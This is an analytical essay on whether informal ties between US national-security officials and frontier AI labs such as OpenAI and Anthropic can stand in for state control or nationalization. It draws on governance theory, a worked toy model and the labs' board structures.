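# Informal national-security ties to AI labs as a substitute for state control

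## The question and its background

Informal national-security ties are links between the US government and AI companies through individual people, which give the state no legal right to direct a company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has such a link through Paul Nakasone, who joined its board in 2024. Nakasone is a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic-intelligence service. The government has announced no shareholding in OpenAI.

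Nationalization may be unnecessary if officials can get most of what they want through people they know and trust inside the leading AI companies. But these ties may give officials less influence than they appear to, since a company can listen to a former general and still do as it likes. Ties that do influence a company could also give the company influence over the officials who are supposed to judge it.

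The ties take three main forms. Former intelligence and defense officials sit on the companies' boards and advisory councils or work on their staff. Some employees hold security clearances, which make them eligible to receive classified information and which the government can withdraw. Since 2025, the Army Reserve has commissioned technology executives as part-time officers in a unit called Detachment 201.

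### Why governments care about frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These models are general-purpose, so a system that repairs a bank's software can also search a rival state's software for weaknesses, and one that helps a biologist may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, lists cyber operations, biological risk, intelligence, military planning and economic management among the areas where frontier models could matter to a state.

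Cyber operations are the most concrete of these so far. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. By early June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review argues that a lab which holds back a model has already conceded the premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This slightly overstates the concession, since a drug company can delay a risky product without inviting the government to run the company. But withholding a model does make it harder for a lab to tell officials that its releases are not the government's concern.

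Rivalry with China makes all of this more pressing, because each government worries about what the other could do with a lead in AI. It also means that informal ties may matter abroad in ways they don't at home. According to the same essay, Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board is one of several moves that strengthen a Chinese perception that frontier AI is an American strategic weapons project. A board appointment can have that effect even if it never changes the company's decisions.

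### Between regulation and ownership

Nationalization means the state takes ownership of a company, or of its AI work, and with that the right to run it. Arm's-length regulation is at the other end of the range of state control. The state and the company deal as separate parties under public rules, and each can refuse or sanction the other. For example, a regulator can fine a company, and the company can take the regulator to court.

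Much of what governments do falls in the middle. In 2024, the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed calling this soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over a private industry through many policy tools, without full ownership. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes every version of the idea, uses "soft" nationalization only for equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals, which Cheng and Katzke treat as one group of tools among many.

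The US government has several formal tools that stop short of owning a lab outright:

- Procurement lets an agency write its terms into a contract and take its business elsewhere if a company refuses them.
- Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, and in the summer of 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, the department imposed and then lifted such controls on Anthropic's latest models.
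- The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, lets the president place demands on private industry for national defense; the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers share safety-test results.
- A supply-chain designation marks a company as a security risk and restricts its place in government work, a step the Pentagon took against Anthropic in 2026.
- An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, with whatever votes or vetoes the deal includes.

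A former official on a board has none of these powers. Such a person can influence the company only through advice, access and trust, or because the company knows the government could use its formal powers if the advice fails.

### Three forecasts of state control

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He concluded that its military and political consequences would push the US government to organize a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would combine the frontier research now spread across competing companies into one national effort. On this forecast, informal ties are at most a step toward state control, because a government that believes a decisive technology is months away will want to control it.

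Cheng and Katzke replied the same year that this was one narrow and unlikely scenario. By their account, AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, while nuclear research in the 1940s had no comparable industry. They expect policymakers to fear that a takeover would damage the American lead by reducing competition, incentives and variety of approach. The companies would also be very hard to seize. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI work is so entangled with the rest of their business that seizing even the labs alone would provoke heavy legal and political resistance.

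Cheng and Katzke mainly argue, though, that the government does not need to own the labs. It wants control over specific things, such as cyber capabilities, weapons development and China's access to the technology, and has little need to run a consumer chatbot. A combination of narrower tools could give it that control at lower cost. They sort these tools into thirteen groups, each ranging from mild to severe. Under oversight, for example, the government might begin with monitoring and end by stationing permanent liaisons inside a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors. Under management, it might begin with advisers and move on to a joint public-private committee, seats on the board or approval of senior executives. They still consider total nationalization possible, as a last resort.

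For the board seats on that list, Cheng and Katzke have in mind directors whom the government forces on a company, as in the 2008 federal intervention in the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. OpenAI, by contrast, chose Nakasone itself. Cheng and Katzke's theory therefore supports the claim that the state can do without ownership much more strongly than the claim that it can do without legal power.

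An early critic of the argument accepted that outright nationalization might not happen but doubted the reasons given. The critic thought that market value, legal obstacles and a national preference for private enterprise matter a good deal to a government that regards AI as a normal technology, but would matter much less to one seriously alarmed about superintelligence or about losing control of it. A sufficiently frightened government would solve the economic and legal problems, and the result would be nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. The response in defense of soft nationalization was mostly about timing. Policymakers think about present security problems while AI researchers think about superintelligence, and that gap may take three to five years to close. In the meantime, governments will try milder tools, and how well those work will help decide whether they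 go further.

This seems a fair answer to the objection for the next few years, but it doesn't seem to address the case the critic had in mind. The disagreement depends on how alarmed the government becomes, which nobody can infer from the companies' share prices.

The third forecast, an essay in The Cairo Review, draws on two more years of events. It appeared after the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and it describes an escalation in stages. The government first seeks visibility through reporting, model evaluations and security requirements. It then makes some permissions conditional, for instance by restricting who may use a dangerous model. Operational integration follows, with classified development work, secure facilities and priority for the state's needs. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint the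 government or a crisis occurs.

Four developments could speed up the move toward state control: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Some in Congress are already thinking about nationalization. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which the essay interprets as contingency planning.

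On this view, the labs will most likely come to resemble the defense-industrial base, the private companies that build weapons and equipment for the US military. Shareholders still own these companies, but the companies work with the government through classified channels, employ people with security clearances, report to the government and put its needs first in a crisis. A government takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly, whereas the defense-industry model is familiar.

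The forecast thus treats clearances as one part of a regime that also includes the formal measures of mandatory reporting and government priority. The essay also offers some evidence of softer influence. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary channel for labs to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but it set up no licensing system. Even so, several AI executives reportedly came to believe that the government expected early access and continuous consultation around major launches. An expectation can evidently shape behavior without a legal duty. But by then the government had also intervened to restrict access to one of Anthropic's models, so it is hard to say how much of the companies' cooperation was truly voluntary.

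### Public ownership as a live proposal in 2026

These forecasts treat ownership as remote, but politicians began to consider it seriously in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock into a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could use them to block company decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

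Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the tax would fall on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and that the fund could never sell its stock. Sanders's office expects a yearly payout of 5%, or just over $1,000 a person. The money would have to come from shareholder dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

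President Trump's version is voluntary. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on June 5 (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That morning David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, reports emerged that the company might give the government 5%, with the aim that other labs would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House by then. It is unclear whether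 anything came of OpenAI's offer.

Sanders wants ownership to let the public refuse a development it considers harmful, and half the voting stock would bring the state close to full nationalization. Trump has talked mainly about money. A small financial stake might weaken the government's will to restrain a lab, because doing so would reduce its revenue. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values 2% of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to want the company to grow.

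The size of a stake is also a poor guide to the power it brings. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting federal grants into shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* notes that this made the government Intel's largest shareholder without a new appropriation from Congress. In U.S. Steel the administration holds a "golden share", which lets it veto certain business decisions, and the R Street Institute reports that it has used this power to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. The golden share is the more relevant precedent for directing an AI lab, though officials have not said they would seek one.

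Calls for full nationalization have continued on the left. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman made a more urgent case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

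Meanwhile, the government has taken stakes in more private companies. In June, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted roughly 20. In late 2026, CBS News reported about twice as many in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, although the two counts may not use the same rules. On December 2, Primack (2026) reported in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the next stake could be in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs depend on. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) noted that Trump had not yet taken the proposal to Nvidia and that the administration had disclosed no size, price or timeline.

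## What it would take for influence to replace control

When officials have someone they trust inside a lab, that person can help them in several ways, some much stronger than others. There are five grades of influence:

- Information: officials learn what the company has built and what it plans to do.
- Access: officials know whom to call, and the person they call has the authority to help.
- Persuasion: the company changes its mind because someone it trusts gave it a good reason.
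- Veto: officials can stop something that the company wants to do.
- Command: officials can make the company do something that it doesn't want to do.

Whether officials can veto a company's decisions or just try to persuade it becomes clear only when the company refuses them. If the officials then have to drop the matter, they had no veto.

Informal ties on their own allow only persuasion. A former general on a board can ask how well a lab guards its models, put the chief executive in touch with the right office at the Pentagon, and argue for delaying a launch. However, the general has only one vote among several and, as a director, must cast it in the company's interest. The government may damage an employee's career by withdrawing their security clearance, but that doesn't give it the right to tell the employer what to build. An executive who accepts a reserve commission has to obey orders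 as an officer, but the Army can't use those orders to run the executive's company.

Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, makes a similar distinction. In hierarchical coordination, a government can force others to act against their own interests. Voluntary coordination works either by bargaining, where the parties trade concessions but keep their original preferences, or by arguing, where their preferences change. Arguing is the main role of a former official on a lab's board.

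Börzel also notes that when one side is far more powerful than the other, the consequences of refusing can be so serious that voluntary coordination becomes largely hierarchical. A lab that needs the government's help with chips, electricity and permits may therefore treat a friendly suggestion as an order. The pressure then comes from the government's power over the permits rather than from the friend who passed on the suggestion.

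### What a government could want from a lab

Whether persuasion is enough depends on what the government wants. If a lab were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, the government would want to know what the lab's models can do, preferably before they go on sale. It would want the lab to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a spy who copies the weights has the model. It would also want assurance that its armed forces could use the models. The Cairo Review expects a military that depends on frontier AI to demand "assured access and override rights", meaning access the company can't cut off and a way to set aside the company's limits on use.

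The government might also want a say over release, so that it could delay or restrict a dangerous model. It would want to deny the technology to rivals, above all China. Finally, it might want to direct some of the research, for example by having the lab work on defenses against cyberattacks before it improves a model's ability to carry them out.

At best, the three kinds of tie could contribute the following:

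| What the state may want | Former officials on boards and staff | Employees with clearances | Executives commissioned as officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of capabilities | Ask informed questions; share what the company allows | Discuss classified threats and test results with officials | Explain the technology in general terms |
| Protection of model weights | Press management to spend more on security | Receive secret warnings about foreign spies | Advise on good practice |
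| Assured military use | Argue for taking defense work | Carry out classified work that the company has accepted | Help the Army use the tools; cannot promise supply |
| A say over release | Argue for delay; cast one vote, if on the board | Explain a secret risk to colleagues cleared to hear it | Pass on the military's concerns |
| Denial to rivals | Argue against risky customers and partners | Learn which customers worry the intelligence agencies | Little |
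| Direction of research | Suggest priorities | Work on the government's classified problems | Describe problems the military needs to solve |

Informal ties look most useful for learning what a lab's models can do, because for that the government mostly needs information and access. They may also work fairly well for protecting model weights, since the company has its own reasons to guard its most valuable property. When the company and the government already want the same thing, a warning from a trusted person can be enough.

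Military use is harder to secure through influence, because the government wants it guaranteed. A company may well help the armed forces voluntarily. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the NSA to assist with cyber operations against China. But a company can withdraw voluntary help, and military planners have to allow for that possibility.

An informal tie reaches only one company at a time, which is a further problem for controlling release and denying access to rivals. If a former official on one lab's board persuades it to hold back a model or turn away a customer, a competitor without such a director can take the business. The first lab then has a good reason to stop listening. A law or an export control covers all the companies, so none loses out to the others by complying.

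Personal ties may not even be the government's best source of information. Public reports suggest that during the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5, Amazon's cloud business, which had a commercial relationship with the lab, alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that informal ties make nationalization unnecessary rests on four premises:

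1. The state needs certain things from a frontier lab, such as knowledge of its models and a say over their release.
2. Nationalization matters only as a means of getting these things.
3. Informal ties supply them.
4. The ties keep supplying them when the company and the state disagree.

If all of this is true, nationalization is unnecessary. Each premise is open to a serious objection, though the objections are not equally damaging.

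"The state" may not have a single set of needs. *Embedded Autonomy* (Evans 1995), a study of how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries, treats phrases like "the state wants" as shorthand for a group of officials having a project, which officials elsewhere may oppose. An intelligence agency might want to exploit a model's hacking skills in secret while the Commerce Department wants American companies to sell the model abroad. A retired general probably has better contacts at the intelligence agency than at Commerce. A tie may therefore serve one agency very well without helping the government as a whole decide what it wants. The government may still have needs, but someone has to settle what they are through a proper procedure rather than in a private conversation with a board member.

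Nationalization also has purposes other than security. Senator Sanders, for example, wants public ownership partly so that citizens share in the profits. A security official might be more persuaded that an owner can decide the cases no agreement foresaw. Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008) treats arrangements between governments and private bodies, whether written or informal, as incomplete contracts, because nobody can provide for every future event. This matters a lot for AI, because developers can't fully predict what their next model will do. When something unforeseen happens, officials with only informal ties to a lab have to hope that its managers will ask for advice. A law giving officials broad power to decide such cases would close much of the same gap without public ownership, so this is an argument for formal control more than for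 ownership.

The claim that informal ties supply what the state needs is the easiest to test, and it fails for anything that requires a veto or command. Ties may also provide less information than the claim assumes. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that the more technically complex a field is, the less a government can control those it has entrusted with a task. A director who spent a career in signals intelligence still depends on management to explain what a new model can do. The government could encourage more technically skilled people to join the labs. That would improve its knowledge, but they would have no more power than the director to stop a launch.

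The hardest premise to defend is that ties keep working through a disagreement. The best argument for it is that people who have worked together for years don't want to ruin the relationship over one dispute. Scharpf (2000), in *Institutions in Comparative Policy Research*, acknowledges that long habits of successful cooperation can make each side willing to accept a short-term sacrifice, which is one explanation for the long partnership between employers and unions in Austria. But he also gives three cases where such habits failed to preserve cooperation. Germany's "Concerted Action" between government, employers and unions broke down in the early 1970s, the Netherlands suspended coordinated wage-setting for a time in the same decade, and Sweden's centralized wage-setting eroded in the 1980s. He concludes that a general incentive to cooperate is unlikely to survive a sustained conflict over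 goals or over the organizations' own interests.

*Notes Toward a Theory of Multilevel Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 2001) argues that when every government in a European negotiation can refuse, they can agree only on solutions that each prefers to the status quo. Side payments and package deals sometimes help, but a major conflict of interest will usually block an agreement. A lab and a government with no formal powers over it would be in much the same position. The government might offer a contract in return for better security, for instance, but the lab could reject any deal it liked less than carrying on as before.

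A defender of informal ties could reply that this overlooks persuasion. A trusted insider might change what the company wants, ending the disagreement before anyone has to refuse anything. This seems plausible when the dispute is about facts. A lab that doubts that foreign spies are after its weights may change its mind once a cleared employee has seen the evidence. Persuasion is much less plausible when both sides know the facts and disagree about what is right, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

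A weaker version of the argument holds up better against these objections. It holds that informal ties are enough if the government also has formal powers short of ownership. Officials would handle most daily business through personal contacts, and could use contracts, export controls or emergency powers when a company refused something important. Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization is close to this view, as is the defense-industry model that The Cairo Review expects.

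The weaker version, in which informal ties work only when a legal power also exists, is much more believable. But this is a large concession, because it makes ties a complement to formal control rather than a substitute for it.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists have studied this combination of voluntary cooperation and legal power for decades and call it the shadow of hierarchy. Börzel traces the idea to work by Scharpf and Renate Mayntz in the 1990s. Hierarchy means decisions that a legislature or an executive can impose. The shadow is how the possibility of such a decision affects people who are still negotiating. For example, companies may agree to something voluntarily because they expect a law if they don't.

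Börzel explains that a company would often prefer not to cooperate with a government, because cooperation takes time and money and the company has no built-in duty to serve the public interest. If the government threatens to impose a decision, the company must instead choose between a voluntary agreement and a rule it may like even less. Once the company has agreed, the same threat discourages it from breaking its promise. The government can also review the result and step in if the agreement serves only the companies.

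Héritier and Lehmkuhl argue that companies respond to how likely legislators are to carry out a threat to legislate, and to how they would do so. For example, in the Florence Energy Forum, where specialized agencies and private companies worked out rules for the European Union's energy market, the European Commission left much of the detail to the participants but kept the threat of legislation, which it used to push them past deadlocks.

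The evidence from environmental policy is more mixed. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, asked whether European industries need this kind of pressure to regulate themselves. In Héritier and Lehmkuhl's account of the research, the plastics industry began to regulate itself because it feared legislation, and the paper industry because it feared stricter legislation. Neither industry then faced much official control over whether it kept its promises, so self-regulation was ineffective in plastics. But it worked in paper, because companies had strong market incentives to do what the policy required.

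The paper industry suggests that the threat of law is not the only thing that makes cooperation work. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue more generally that researchers have overlooked "functional equivalents" to the shadow of hierarchy, meaning other things that can have the same effect. They write about places where the state is too weak to enforce its own rules, which is hardly true of the United States, but the point still applies. A lab's commercial interest in keeping its weights secret could make it cooperate on security without any threat. It has no such interest in postponing a profitable launch, so the government probably does need the threat of law to get a delay.

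The same research helps explain why a powerful government would bother with informal ties. Börzel points out that the stronger the government's power to impose decisions, the more reason companies have to cooperate and the less reason the government has to involve them. Governments still involve companies when they lack something the companies have, usually expertise. In Börzel's account, a government that is too weak also risks capture, partly because it may lack the knowledge to judge what the public interest requires. The US government can impose export controls on a lab within days, but it relies on the labs for much of what it knows about their models. The labs therefore have a reason to cooperate, but they can also steer the result more easily because the government lacks knowledge.

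A government's threat to legislate is weaker when its departments disagree. In the plastics and paper cases, the threat was less credible because the Commission's environment department would have preferred legislation while its enterprise department favored self-regulation. Washington has a similar problem. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision about Fable 5, without it being clear who had the authority to make it. A lab with ties to several agencies can look for the one most likely to take its side.

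### An invented example

A small calculation makes it easier to see how ties and threats interact. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a company goes along with a government request when

g + p × S ≥ c

Here c is what complying with the request would cost the company, and g is goodwill, the cost the company would accept just to stay on good terms with officials. S is the company's loss if the government used its formal powers, and p is the probability that it would do so after a refusal. The company's expected penalty for refusing is p × S.

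Suppose the company's goodwill g is 20, the probability of a penalty p is 0.3, and the size of the penalty S is 200. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 200 = 60, so the company accepts requests that cost it up to 20 + 60 = 80. If the government had no formal powers, S would be zero, and informal ties alone could get the company to accept only requests that cost it up to 20 at this level of goodwill.

Now suppose the government has its powers back, but the company has made friends there who trust it, take its calls and argue against punishing it, so p drops from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected penalty falls to 20, and the company accepts requests costing up to 40. The friendships have halved the government's control without changing its legal powers.

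Friendships might also increase goodwill, but in this example goodwill would have to rise from 20 to 60 just to bring the limit back to 80. More generally, a tie that makes officials reluctant to act leaves the government better off only if the gain in goodwill exceeds S times the fall in p. If S were 50 instead of 200, the same fall in p would lower the limit by only 10. So a government with strong formal powers has more to lose from these friendships than a government with weak ones.

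Ties can also strengthen control, even without affection. Suppose a request would cost the company 100, so that it would refuse at the original limit of 80. If a cleared employee learns of a real threat and convinces the managers that the request is partly in their own interest, its net cost to them might fall to 70, and the company would agree. People with inside knowledge might also help officials notice broken promises, making punishment more likely. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the company accepts requests costing up to 100. A tie therefore helps the government when it gives officials better information or gives the company better reasons to agree, but harms the government when it makes officials unwilling to use their powers.

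The example also shows why cooperation in quiet times is poor evidence about control. A request that costs the company 10 succeeds in every version, even the one where the government has no formal powers, so an outsider would see the same friendly relationship each time. Only an expensive request would reveal the difference, and governments may go years without making one.

Threats also have limits. With goodwill at 20 and S at 200, the company would refuse any request costing more than 220, even if it were certain that the government would punish it. A lab that believed it was close to AGI might value its independence more than it feared any fine or lost contract. The government would then need a larger penalty or the legal right to take the decision away from the company's managers. Nationalization could still provide that right, although engineers who object to a takeover can resign.

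The formula oversimplifies by treating goodwill and threats as separate. If the company resents the threat so much that its goodwill falls to zero, the original limit drops from 80 to 60. A government that threatens constantly may lose some of the cooperation it used to get without threats, which is a good reason to have people who can settle small disputes before anyone mentions a penalty.

### Embedded autonomy

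Evans's work on the computer industry offers one account of when close ties to companies help a state. Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build up their own computer companies during the 1970s and 1980s. In the arrangement Evans found most effective, officials had close links to industry, through which they learned what companies could do and negotiated over policy. They also belonged to a bureaucracy that had its own goals, hired on merit and rewarded its staff with long careers. Evans called this seemingly contradictory combination embedded autonomy.

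Officials need both close ties to industry and a strong organization behind them. Without the ties, they lack good information and can't rely on companies to carry out their plans. If they have plenty of contacts but no strong organization, they can't get past the separate interests of the companies they deal with. South Korea came fairly close to this ideal, while Brazil and India managed it only in part.

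Evans's theory fits the calculation above quite well, although he was writing about governments that wanted to create an industry rather than restrain one that already leads the world. Links to industry can give officials better information and help them persuade companies, while independence keeps p from falling as friendships grow. By this standard, the number of former officials at a lab matters less than whether current officials would still act against it.

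It also matters whether a tie connects organizations or individuals. In the states that Evans calls predatory, which take from society and give little back, businesses have links to individual officeholders rather than to the state as an organization. The United States is not such a state, but ties through individuals are weak there too. A retired general's contacts belong to the general, and they lose value as former colleagues leave the government. The voluntary model tests that labs carry out with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation link organizations, so they can continue after staff change. They also leave records that another official can check.

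Evans also raised the concern that embedded autonomy, in its original form, connected the state to industrial capital but excluded other groups. Cases such as social democracy in Austria led Evans to suggest that links to a wider range of groups, including labor, might last better. The informal ties between Washington and the labs are similarly narrow because they run mainly through defense and intelligence. As a result, officials may understand a model's uses for the NSA much better than its effects on the rest of society.

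Even a well-designed relationship may not last. Evans found that state support in Brazil, India and South Korea helped local companies grow until foreign corporations such as IBM wanted them as partners. The companies could then get technology and market power from these partners, so the state lost much of its leverage over them. Similarly, a frontier lab that needs the government's contracts and permits today may need them much less after a few more years of growth. In the terms of the example, S would fall even if officials were as willing to act as before.

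## Former officials on boards, councils and staff

A former official can join a frontier lab as a director, a trustee, an adviser or an employee. These positions carry very different powers, though they are easily lumped together as signs that a lab is close to the government.

| Position | Examples | What the person can decide | Whom the person serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Paul Nakasone at OpenAI; Chris Liddell at Anthropic | Casts one vote on the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions | The company or foundation, and its legal purpose |
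| Trustee | Richard Fontaine at Anthropic | Helps elect and remove most of the directors | The purpose of the trust |
| Adviser | Roy Blunt and David Cohen at Anthropic | Nothing; managers can ignore the advice | The company, for as long as both sides want the arrangement |
| Employee | Dan Driscoll at OpenAI | Whatever managers delegate | The company's managers |

None of these positions puts the person under a government agency's orders. Nakasone doesn't report to the NSA, and the NSA can't remove him from OpenAI's board or tell him how to vote. The military can in some circumstances recall a retired regular officer to active duty, but that wouldn't give it a claim to the officer's board seat.

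### Whom a director serves

A director of an American company owes it two main legal duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and those of any other organization. A director who voted for a contract to please a former agency, knowing that the contract was bad for the company, would break this duty. It also generally forbids directors from passing on confidential information from board meetings.

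This limits what a former intelligence chief can do for former colleagues. Suppose the NSA wanted to know what an unreleased OpenAI model could do. Nakasone could urge the company's managers to brief the agency, but he couldn't properly hand over the test results himself. He also couldn't tell his fellow directors classified information he had learned at the NSA, because former officials must keep protecting it after they leave.

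The labs' unusual legal forms give their directors more freedom than most directors have. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A former official on its board could therefore vote to delay a dangerous model even if the delay cost shareholders money. But another director could weigh the same interests and vote to release it, and the Pentagon would have no right to overrule the board.

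OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, which develops and sells the models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across both. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's move toward a conventional business structure, explains that the committee has a duty solely to the mission and must not consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A retired American general on the committee can argue that good security serves that mission, but has no mandate to put American interests first.

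The attorneys general of California and Delaware have authority over the Foundation because it is a charity. They spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, which the company completed in October 2025, and obtained commitments about its governance. However, they are state officials and don't act for the NSA or the Pentagon.

### Nakasone and OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment on June 13, 2024, about four months after he left the NSA. He had also been the longest-serving leader of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare organization. OpenAI gave cybersecurity as its main reason for appointing him. It wanted to protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customers' data, and hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks.

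These are plausible reasons to want a former NSA director. OpenAI and the government both want the weights kept safe, so Nakasone could do useful work on this for years without having to choose between the company and his former colleagues.

Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, saw OpenAI's creation of the safety committee as an attempt to repair the company's reputation after several senior people had left over its treatment of safety. The magazine objected to OpenAI using safety concerns to push through the appointment. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance secrets in 2013, also condemned the appointment.

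Nakasone's position became more powerful as the committee changed. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee that May, it could only make recommendations, which the full board could reject. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. Its members included Sam Altman, who as chief executive was poorly placed to review his own company's safety independently.

The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and is chaired by Zico Kolter, an independent director and safety researcher. Inside Philanthropy lists Nakasone as a member and says the committee can require fixes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. Not For Private Gain describes this as an effective right to approve or halt releases, but qualifies it with "supposedly", since a power on paper may be hard to use against a management that wants to launch.

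Nakasone's seat on the committee is probably the closest that any former national-security official at the labs comes to having a veto. But the veto belongs to the whole committee, so he has to persuade other members to use it. He would breach his duty if he voted for a delay because the NSA wanted one, without believing that it served OpenAI's mission. The government can therefore benefit from the committee's power when members independently share its concern, but it cannot make them use that power.

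Nakasone was still on OpenAI's board in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Board deliberations are private, so outsiders can't tell whether he has ever changed a decision. The public record also doesn't show whether he drew the company toward defense work. In late 2024, some months after he joined, OpenAI agreed to combine its systems with the defense company Anduril's data on drone threats. But it had already removed a blanket ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, before he arrived. OpenAI's growing interest in defense may be more a cause of his appointment than a result of it.

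#### A serving official on the same committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Christiano is a current official, not a former one. He is a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models, including their national-security capabilities. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend.

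Christiano's link to the government looks much more direct than Nakasone's, since Christiano still has a government job. But to manage the conflict of interest, he is to recuse himself at the center from all model evaluations and every matter concerning OpenAI. If he follows these terms, he can't use what he learns at OpenAI to help the government test models from OpenAI or its competitors.

The government therefore loses some of his expertise while he holds both roles. It may still gain if he improves the committee's decisions, but that benefit would come from OpenAI governing itself well rather than from the government learning more.

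His stated reasons for joining also have little to do with serving the Commerce Department. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thinks neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable. He wants domestic and international coordination, but he also says outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior and results they can verify. That is sensible advice for the government too, because officials who follow it don't have to trust a lab based on who sits on its board.

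### Fontaine and Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, a former official can influence who becomes a director without sitting on the board. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove most of the board. One of its trustees is Richard Fontaine, who advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy and now runs the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank in Washington.

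Fontaine was still a trustee in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global-health executive who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, the newly appointed astrophysicist. One seat was empty. Stubbs also has a national-security connection, as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

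The government doesn't choose any of these people. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee, Anthropic said that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. When Bernanke was appointed, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, don't share in its profits and are independent of its management and investors. This gives them less reason to favor a profitable launch but doesn't make them more answerable to the state.

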